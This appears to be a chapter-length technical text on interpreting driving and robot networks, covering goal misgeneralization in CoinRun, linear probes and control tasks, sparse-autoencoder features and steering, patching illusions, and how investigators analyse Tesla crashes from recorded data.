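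The coin detector responded to coins and raised the value, so it seemed just as easy to interpret. But in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained similar networks and then put the coin in random places. The figure generally ran past it to the end of the level. In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. The network that Hilton and colleagues published also runs past moved coins.

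The earlier analysis may still have been right about what activated the detector and how the detector affected the value in ordinary levels, where a coin reliably meant the end was near. Neither finding shows that the network steers towards coins, and only moving the coin could test that.

Langosco and colleagues also found that their network's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. The estimate predicted the character's actions poorly. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the character ran straight through in all 114 cases.

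Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure with newly trained networks. Networks trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere. A success rate alone can hide the failure, because the character often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The network's small lead could come from being better at avoiding hazards.

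### Units for still and moving content

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, tested whether units in video networks respond to movement or to what single frames show. They made two kinds of video pairs. One kind has the same frames in a different order, so only the still content matches. The other has the same movement in a different visual style, so the colours and textures differ. For each unit $i$ they measured how strongly its activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two videos correlate across many pairs of kind $F$:

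$$s_F^i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1(i), z_2(i)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(z_1(i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(z_2(i)\big)}}$$

A unit counts as static if only the pairs with the same frames give a correlation above 0.5, as dynamic if only the pairs with the same movement do, and as joint if both do.

Kowal and colleagues also divided whole layers into static and dynamic percentages, but these are easy to misread. They list the last layer of one network as 21.4% dynamic, although by the 0.5 rule it had no specialised dynamic units. Their formula produces a substantial dynamic percentage even when the correlation is zero. Converted back to average correlations, their results for the last layer are:

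| Network | Training videos | Same frames, new order | Same movement, new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | Kinetics | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Slow-Only | Something-Something | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Fast-Only | Kinetics | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Fast-Only | Something-Something | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Slow-Only is the type of classifier that often named the action suggested by the background instead of the one the person was performing. It takes 8 widely spaced frames, while Fast-Only takes 32 closely spaced ones. When Slow-Only was trained on Kinetics, a general collection of action videos, shuffling the frames hardly changed the activations in its last layer. Something-Something includes pairs of actions that look alike in single frames, such as moving an object left and moving it right. When trained on Something-Something, the same architecture developed dynamic units, which respond to movement. Its weak response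 to movement after training on Kinetics therefore came at least partly from the data.

An engineer could shuffle the four frames from the car at dusk in the same way. If the activations hardly change, the network has little basis for distinguishing a pedestrian stepping off the kerb from one standing still.

### Training a probe

A probe avoids the problem of naming neurons, because the engineer chooses the quantity in advance and the probe can combine all the neurons in a layer. The simplest kind is linear. From the activations $h$, it predicts

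$$\hat y = w^{\top} h + b$$

To train it for distance, the engineer runs the finished network on recorded drives and stores the activations $h_i$ of one layer for each frame, with the true distance $y_i$ from a laser scanner or a simulator. The network's own weights stay fixed. The engineer then chooses the probe's weights to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(w^{\top} h_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

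where $\lambda$ discourages large weights that fit accidents of the training frames. The last step is to test the probe on drives that it has not seen. Successive frames are nearly identical, so if frames from one drive were in both the training and the test sets, the probe could succeed by remembering them.

*MotionMEM* (2026) applies this procedure to a robot policy. It divides the episodes into five groups and predicts each group with a probe trained on the other four. To predict a category, it fits one linear function per category and picks the category with the largest output. It gives every episode equal weight so that long ones don't dominate.

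A linear probe can recover a quantity accurately even when the network represents it incorrectly. Of the two networks that braked at the same distance, one stored $d + 10$ and the other stored $d$. A linear probe would read the true distance perfectly from both, because it would learn to subtract the 10 for the first network.

### Controls for what the probe itself has learned

A powerful probe can learn to compute the feature that the engineer hopes to find in the network. In the extreme case, a large probe trained to find pedestrians in raw camera frames is a new pedestrian detector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it.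 Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising each word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

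The three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the large one could memorise almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. For the car, an engineer could give each street a random label, train the probe to predict the labels, and test it on new frames from the same streets. If the probe does well, it can recognise streets, and its pedestrian predictions may be based on which streets usually have pedestrians.

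*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike any real language task, because the best strategy for random labels is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored so well on random labels that it would have ranked as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that identify each word make random labels easier to learn, so a high score on random labels isn't due to the probe alone. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a check on whether the activations contain the property.

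### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word representations pretrained on other text. When the networks learned their word representations from scratch, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still almost the same for both networks.

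In a stricter test, the network only had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random places in half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe of the network's activations could still tell whether a string contained a "c" far more accurately than chance. Similarly, the activations of a driving network built on a pretrained vision-language model may contain a great deal of information about pedestrians that the network doesn't use to drive.

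Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a similar gap in four robot policies. They kept the scene unchanged but named a different object in the instruction. Probes could accurately read the newly requested object from the activations, but in simulation the robots went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The instruction still affected the robots' behaviour. On one set of tasks, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut the success of one policy, π0.5, from 98% to 12%.

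A model may still use the information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), robots tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could read more accurately, though this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Which hand was late

*Which Hand Was Late?* compares what a probe reads from a model with the model's answers. Two simulated robot arms open a locked door, one by turning a key and the other by pushing. An attempt can fail because one hand acts too late or because the push is too weak. The researchers showed two frames of each attempt to Qwen3-VL 8B, a general-purpose vision-language model, and asked it in three wordings whether a particular hand had been late. The table shows how well the answers and the probes separated late attempts from weak ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

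| | Key hand late | Pushing hand late |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, worst wording | 0.468 | 0.368 |
| Answer, best wording | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Probe on the model's final state | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Probe on an ordinary image network | 1.000 | 0.968 |

The state always contained the information, but the answer reflected it only for some wordings of the question. An engineer who had only asked the model might have concluded that it could not detect the delay.

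The study also tries to explain the wrong answers. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" depends on its final state along a single direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. The cosine between the two was −0.010 for one hand and 0.020 for the other, no larger than for two random directions. This can't fully explain the errors, because when the researchers first showed the model a successful attempt for comparison, its typical score for the key hand rose from 0.497 to 0.971 while the cosine stayed near zero, at 0.011.

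A state can contain the same fact more than once. Suppose it stores a quantity $y$ as the two numbers $100y$ and $y$. A probe trained to keep its weights small relies almost entirely on the first number, while the model may compute its answer from only the second. Both recover $y$ exactly, even though the cosine between their directions is 0.01. A mismatch between the two directions therefore doesn't show that the answer is independent of $y$.

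The probe on the language model may also have detected only where the arms were, rather than which one was late. In the main experiment, both arms followed a fixed schedule, so their positions at a given moment were enough to tell which one was late. Probes on the camera images could have used the same cue, and they scored no more than 0.63 when the arms started at random times.

### Probing for the pedestrian at dusk

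Suppose the engineer trains a probe on other dusk recordings, and it detects the pedestrian in the frames from the failed drive. Information about her was then still present at that layer. It may have been lost in a later one, so the engineer can repeat the test on later layers, up to the last one before the planned speed. If the probe detects her even there, the fault probably lies in how the network turns its activations into a speed. But the information might only be left over from pretraining, in a form that the planned speed never depended on. To find out, the engineer has to change the activations and see whether the speed changes.

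Ravichander and colleagues' results suggest that failing to find her with the probe could be more informative than finding her, because the network can't respond to her without information about her, but could have that information and not use it. This holds only if the probe was capable of finding her. It may have failed because, like the car, it was trained on too few examples of dark coats at dusk. It may also have been trained to predict the wrong quantity. A network could brake according to the time left before a collision, $d/v$, where $d$ is the distance and $v$ is the closing speed. A linear probe for $d$ might then do badly at varying speeds, even though the network tracks the danger well.

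The engineer can check the probe on other pedestrians in dark coats at dusk and try a more flexible probe with a control task. The engineer can also erase the pedestrian from the frames and run the network again. If a layer's activations stay exactly the same, that layer retains no information about her. If they differ, it retains some, but the signal may be too weak for the network to use.

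## Sparse features and experiments on activations

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a probe can find only what the engineer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to help with both problems. It learns, without labels, to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. The engineer then works out what each feature responds to. The engineer can also test whether the network's output depends on a feature, which a probe alone can't show, by changing the feature while the network runs. If the planned speed changes, the output depends on that feature.

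### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the list of activations $x$ that one layer produces for a frame or a token. An encoder turns $x$ into $m$ numbers, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i u_i$$

The number $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $u_i$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Training chooses the weights, biases and directions to minimise

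$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

on average over many recorded activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second makes every active feature cost something, so most of them stay at zero. Many researchers use a simpler sparsity rule called top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. For a layer of OpenVLA with 4,096 activations, Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

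In the invented layer with two neurons, a pedestrian produced the activations (1, 0), brake lights (0, 1) and a wet road (1, 1). Suppose an autoencoder has learned one direction for each. It can rebuild (1, 1) as a pedestrian plus brake lights, with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or as a wet road alone, with a penalty of about 1.41. The lower penalty favors the wet road, which is usually right, but the result is the same when a pedestrian and brake lights appear together. The sparsity penalty relies on few things being present at once, so it can lead to the wrong features in a rare, crowded scene.

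Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the frames where it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, a 2026 paper on robot policies, instead compares features with events identified independently in recordings of the robot's behaviour. It warns against assuming that the features separate everything cleanly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats explanations of what features represent as hypotheses that need controlled experiments.

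### Removing, raising and replacing a feature

An engineer can zero a feature (ablation), raise it (steering) or give it the value $f_i^{\text{other}}$ that it had in another run (activation patching):

$$x' = x - f_i u_i, \qquad x' = x + \alpha u_i, \qquad x' = x + \big(f_i^{\text{other}} - f_i\big)u_i$$

The rest of the network then runs on $x'$ instead of $x$. If the pedestrian feature was inactive in the frames where the car failed to slow at dusk, zeroing it changes nothing. Raising it tests whether the later layers would slow the car if the signal were there. Patching in its value from a daylight run, in which the car did slow, tests whether a signal of normal strength would have been enough, which is close to the counterfactual test that defines a cause.

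Researchers also differ in what they feed back into the network. Some pass on the decoder's reconstruction, so anything the autoencoder failed to reproduce is lost too. Others keep the original activations and add only the change, as in the formulas above.

### A feature for cars that moves the traffic-light score

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two networks trained on NAVSIM's recorded drives. One, GTRS, scores candidate paths and has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and traffic lights. The researchers inserted an autoencoder just before these outputs, so every candidate path has its own set of active features.

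Motzkus and Bernhard found a group of features that respond to a vehicle ahead. They set each feature to its average value over the data and measured how much the outputs changed. All the outputs depended on the group, including the traffic-light score, which feature 58 affected. They explain this as a learned correlation, because a vehicle close in front often means the car is near a junction or a light.

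The experiment shows that the traffic-light score depends on feature 58. It is less certain that the score depends on the vehicle, because the feature was named from the scenes in which it is strongest. Those scenes may also contain junctions, and the feature may respond to them too. Painting out the vehicle and leaving the junction in place would help to show whether the vehicle matters. In another result, the same group of features affected the collision scores much more strongly for paths that would probably hit the vehicle ahead, as they should in a sound planner.

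The second network, iPad, appears not to use its rear camera. Removing that camera's image changed none of the features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output to the image. They suspect that other networks trained on NAVSIM don't use the rear camera either.

Motzkus and Bernhard also point out a difficulty with outputs that score the absence of a violation. GTRS gives a path the top traffic-light score if the scene contains no traffic light. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the network found evidence of good behaviour, and a method that looks for the features behind it may find nothing useful. Similarly, a collision score of this kind for the car at dusk would be equally high whether the road was empty or the network had missed the pedestrian. They suggest training future networks to score violations and reversing the sign afterwards.

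Finally, they zeroed three features throughout the evaluation. They had chosen one because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. These are the scores for the driving that resulted:

| Score | Autoencoder, nothing removed | Three features zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
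| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Without an autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524, so the edited network also beat the original. The loss of progress suggests that zeroing the features mainly made the car more cautious. Motzkus and Bernhard don't establish what the three zeroed features represent or report the effect of zeroing three others instead.

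A comparison would matter because the score is sensitive to small disturbances. Of the several autoencoders the researchers tried, one with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing removed, while one with 128 scored 0.418. The first score is better than the original network's, although that autoencoder only copied the activations with slight errors. Zeroing the three features produced a larger gain, but that gain is an average over many scenes, so it doesn't show that these features caused any particular failure.

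### When a feature's effect doesn't match its name

Steering can confirm the name given to a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature in the robot policy π0.5 that is active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. When they kept raising its activation, the simulated robot went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature is active while the robot carries something to its destination. When they raised that one, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. They tried each feature on three tasks, and note that steering is imperfect and that a feature can still mix several things.

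Ahmed and colleagues tested more feature names and used controls. In OpenVLA, they held a feature at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached while they fitted the autoencoder. For 12 of 14 movements, such as moving up, this raised the share of steps in which the robot made the named movement from at most 25% to at least 92%. Raising other features, or a random direction in the activations, never increased the share by more than 8 percentage points.

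In π0.5 the effect was reversed. Raising a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% when random features were raised instead. Raising a feature associated with movement along −x, but too unreliably to be named for it, increased the share of +x steps to 100%, and the robot stopped succeeding at the task. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the names are right and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because directions found by ordinary probes also pointed the wrong way.

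A feature's name can predict behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong sign for the effect of an intervention. In a heated house, for example, a high thermometer reading goes along with the heating having been on, but warming the thermometer switches the heating off. A feature could likewise be active during a movement because it helps to limit that movement.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence in a driving network. The planner receives one image from a front camera, the car's motion over the last four seconds and the intended route (left, right or straight). It proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once.

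They first measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three routes and with two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. The features' variance then divides up as follows:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and motion together | 16.9% |
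| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |

About two thirds of the variation therefore does not depend on the image. This fits the earlier finding that planners rely heavily on the car's own motion, but the percentages depend on the design of the experiment. The researchers gave the network routes that turned left where the road had no left turn, and compared a stopped car with a moving one. The image's share would have been larger if the routes and histories had been more similar. Even a small share of the variance can determine whether the car brakes.

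The same features form four groups that indicate the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. This result is weaker than it looks because the route is one of the network's inputs.

For their main comparison, Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to change recorded scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how each feature responded. Separately, they raised each feature and measured how much harder the car braked. If a red light strengthens a feature and that feature makes the network brake, raising the feature should increase braking. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the signs of the two measurements matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the measurements was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

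The method may explain some of this weakness. A red light changes many features at once, but the experiment raised only one at a time, and in the scenes where that feature was already strongest rather than in the edited scenes. Some edits also failed, including one that added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. All the tests were open-loop, so they can't show how the car would have driven after the change. Still, an engineer who saw a feature respond to a red light would have little reason to conclude that the feature makes the car stop.

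### Features tied to particular episodes

Swann and colleagues found that most features of two robot policies belong to particular training recordings. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different episodes. A memorised feature responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and trained a small classifier to label the rest. It uses four measurements: how many times a feature comes on in an episode, in what share of episodes it is ever active, how strong it gets and how long it stays on. For one layer of each policy, the results were:

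| Policy | Fine-tuning data | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO Goal, a small set of simulated tasks | 99.55% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO, 130 simulated tasks | 98.4% |
| π0.5 | DROID, 1,545 tasks | 94.9% |

The pattern suggests that varied data produce more general features. When the researchers increased the activation of memorised features, the robot sometimes drifted in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a recorded behaviour. If a feature specific to one training scene is active during a failure elsewhere, an engineer might treat it as a lead and check that scene's recordings.

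I wouldn't read too much into the absolute percentages, though.

The classifier's formula for LIBERO weights repetition so heavily that a feature which came on exactly once in every episode, such as when the task was finished, would probably count as memorised unless it was unusually strong. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier misclassifies some general features, and recommend comparing the shares between models instead of treating them as absolute measurements. The autoencoder may also add to the memorised share, because if it is trained on a limited number of scenes, it can reduce its error by devoting features to those scenes, regardless of what the policy has learned.

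Ahmed and colleagues blame the fact that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a frame before fitting the autoencoder. Grant, Zhao and Wang, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), also found that an autoencoder has to treat tokens separately to preserve a robot's actions. With separate tokens, Ahmed and colleagues found features whose names still fit in new episodes and even on a new task. But on OpenVLA, these made up at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary (the set of learned directions). The others may be memorised, or they may be general and stand for something that wasn't on the list of possible names.

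### Detecting a failure, describing the network and naming the cause

Ahmed and colleagues built MIND to warn of failures and explain them. At every step, it records which named features are active, how much of the recent past each has been active for, and how often each has switched on and off. A linear model turns this record into a failure score. Because the model is linear, the score can be split exactly into contributions from the named features. A language model then writes a short explanation from the record, without seeing the video.

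As an alarm, MIND works about as well as the same kind of model trained on all the activations. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Policy | Tasks | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Four in simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| OpenVLA | Three sets in simulation | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA | Two in simulation | 0.58, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 |
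| π0.5 | Two on a real robot | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

For LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the first few frames, because failed attempts run longer and a model could have used length to identify them. Many of its failures happened after those frames. On the real robot, the uncertainty ranges include chance performance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect. A variant chosen in advance did better, detecting 8 of 11 failures on one task with one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

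Sparse features computed from the activations can't contain information that the activations lack, but they may make that information easier to use. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small model to correct their planner's choice of path. The model reduced the average error by 3.44% when given the sparse features and by 2.74% when given the original activations.

The explanations were much less successful than the alarms. When Ahmed and colleagues asked the language model about grasping, holding, placing and movement in OpenVLA's episodes, 85% to 89% of its answers matched the record of active features. But it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the stove task, where a real robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the model was right about 3 of the 8 failures that could be scored. Features for holding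 the lid had come on briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it.

Even a correct failure type, such as "never grasped the lid", only describes what happened. In one example from the researchers, a gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged position. That would be more informative than the video alone, but it assumes that the policy relies on the feature for being near the bowl to decide when to close, and that the policy does not represent the distance in any other way.

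To test whether the early closing contributed to the failure, one could rerun the episode and hold the closing feature at zero until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the robot then succeeded, the early closing would count as a cause. Ahmed and colleagues raised features only to check that they affect the policy's actions, and did not try to make failed episodes succeed.

The consequences of a failure can also trigger an alarm. MIND's alarms for π0.5 came a median of 10 steps after the failure onset, when the scene may already look different. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more associated with a certain kind of failure or with success. Such a list is a good place to start, but it would include a feature for an empty gripper no matter why the robot dropped the object.

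### Autoencoders fitted to untrained networks

Sensible features found by an autoencoder are weak evidence about what a trained network has learned if autoencoders also find them in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and they measured how well a model could use the explanation to recognise where in a text the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger networks.

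The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which passes through random layers largely intact. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while those of trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The usual score didn't reflect this difference, but other measures distinguish trained from random networks better. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many features after a computation depend on each feature before it, and finds consistently fewer such dependencies in trained networks than in random ones.

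Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar control on OpenVLA. For an untrained copy of the model, 84% of the autoencoder's features were never active, and none of the others could be given a name that held in new episodes. This is good evidence for the particular names they gave features in the trained model, since holding in new episodes is a much stricter test than sounding sensible. The evidence would be stronger if the control autoencoder had worked better, because one with so many unused features may have missed patterns that were there.

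The control is also more convincing for decisions than for facts about the scene. On the real robot, probes on an untrained copy of π0.5 could still detect the named concepts in its vision-language part with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 after training, because the images and joint positions still enter the network. Probes on the part that produces actions performed at chance in the untrained copy. A feature that tracks an upcoming decision to brake is therefore harder to explain without training than one that tracks a pedestrian, which might partly reflect the image alone.

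### When a replacement works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that activation patching can seem to locate a quantity in a place the network doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

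Only the third neuron normally carries the input to the output. The first follows the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The runs differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, but the patch adds 2 to both neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network normally gives for input 5, although the patch didn't change the third neuron.

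They found a similar case in the language model GPT-2. The model had to supply the last word of sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Copying all the activations of one layer from a sentence with the names in the other order barely changed the model's preference for the right name, strengthening it slightly. Copying the activations along only one direction in that layer weakened the preference by 47%. It is suspicious that part of the layer's activations had more effect than all of them. When the researchers removed the component of the direction that the following weights ignore, the effect shrank to 13.5%. They had good reason to think that the information passes through another place in the model, and a direction there kept most of its effect after the same correction.

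An engineer can use both checks on a driving network. The risk is probably smaller for sparse features than for the direction Makelov and colleagues found, because they searched for the greatest effect, while an autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing activations. But an engineer who picks the most influential of several thousand features is also searching for a large effect. Steering can also easily push a feature beyond its normal range, where the network may respond through connections it never uses in ordinary driving.

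*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues themselves admit that the distinction is artificial in their three-neuron network. One can re-encode its activations so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the input, much as one can re-encode the distance in the two networks that braked alike. The distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where such a re-encoding would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

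### What the dictionary leaves out

A missing feature doesn't show that the network lacks the information. On the real robot, probes found every concept on Ahmed and colleagues' list in both parts of π0.5. At the position in the vision-language part where they looked for names, the dictionary had reliable features for only 14 of these concepts on the stove task and 6 on the cup-stacking task.

Autoencoders also reproduce the activations imperfectly. Those for OpenVLA and π0.5 in simulation left roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder explained 99.5% of the variance, but inserting it still lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496.

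An autoencoder is most likely to lack features for rare things. In the invented recordings, 20 of 10,000 frames at dusk show a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. Without a feature for her, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations a little less accurately in those 20 frames, so training may well use the feature for something more common. The engineer would then find no pedestrian feature in the failed drive, even if the network's activations contained information about her. To check, the engineer can erase her from the frames and see whether the leftover $x - \hat x$ changes. If it does, the activations contain something about her that the features don't show.

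## Investigating a failure from recorded data

Experiments on activations require the network itself and the frames it received. After a crash on a public road, usually only the manufacturer has both, so outside investigators start from whatever the car recorded. In MIT Technology Review's 2016 article *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, founder of the self-driving company nuTonomy, expected an end-to-end system to be hard to examine because its output is "a fairly inscrutable function". But some of the most important questions about a crash don't involve the network.

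### What each record can answer

In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to Tesla about nine crashes in poor visibility. All nine cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for every kind of record in this table except the last:

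| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, pedal and steering data | Did the driver or the software command the movement? |
| Alerts and their timing | Did the system warn the driver early enough? |
| Software version and firmware | Which system was driving? |
| Camera video without annotations | What was there to see? |
| The planned path and the road users shown with it | What did the system put out before the crash? |
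| Counts of training examples with fog, glare or dust | Were such conditions rare in training? |
| The network's weights and its exact inputs | Would the same network do the same again, and what would change its plan? |

In an earlier inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, NHTSA used recorded data to work out how drivers had responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 59 of a group of 109 incidents, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. These findings suggest that many drivers weren't paying attention, but they don't explain why Autopilot failed to react to hazards in plain view.

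Rerunning the network takes more than a video of the drive. The engineer needs the weights that were in the car that day and the images from every camera as the network received them, with the same timing. If the network used the car's speed and route, the engineer needs those too. Rerunning a network with memory also requires frames from before the incident. If the network keeps 90% of its memory from one frame to the next, the influence of an unknown starting state takes 44 frames to fall below 1%, which is 4.4 seconds at ten frames per second.

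The first test is to rerun the network on the recording without changing anything. If the outputs don't match the logged ones, the recording is missing something, and the engineer can't rely on further experiments with it.

### A driver who pressed the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the street ended and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

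The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its first findings in July. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD, but data recovered from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's head of AI had published similar figures three days after the crash, giving the speed as 73 mph and adding that the pedal was still pressed after the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

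The pedal data show that the driver commanded the acceleration, whatever the network was planning, so no saliency map or probe is needed to establish that. The data don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, since the sensor records only how far it moved. The Next Web's summary overstates the NTSB's position by saying the agency blamed the driver for the crash. The NTSB's report is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

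The report also doesn't give the software version or describe how the software works. Even if FSD had been in control, the report alone wouldn't have justified calling this a failure of an end-to-end system.

### Two cars that stopped on the motorway

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which 2020 Tesla Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. One crash was on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m., and the other was on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m.

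The Florida Highway Patrol said it didn't know why the first car had stopped. The news site Electrek matched the crash to one of Tesla's reports to NHTSA by place, car model and time. According to its article *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, the report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld the description of the crash and the software version as confidential, so the public can't tell whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD, or whether an end-to-end network was driving.

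Electrek suggests that the system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Tesla's cars, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. Another possibility is that the driver braked. The engagement status doesn't rule this out, because NHTSA's reporting rules count a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They also count a failed attempt to switch it on. In Katy, the system had been engaged, but the driver had taken over.

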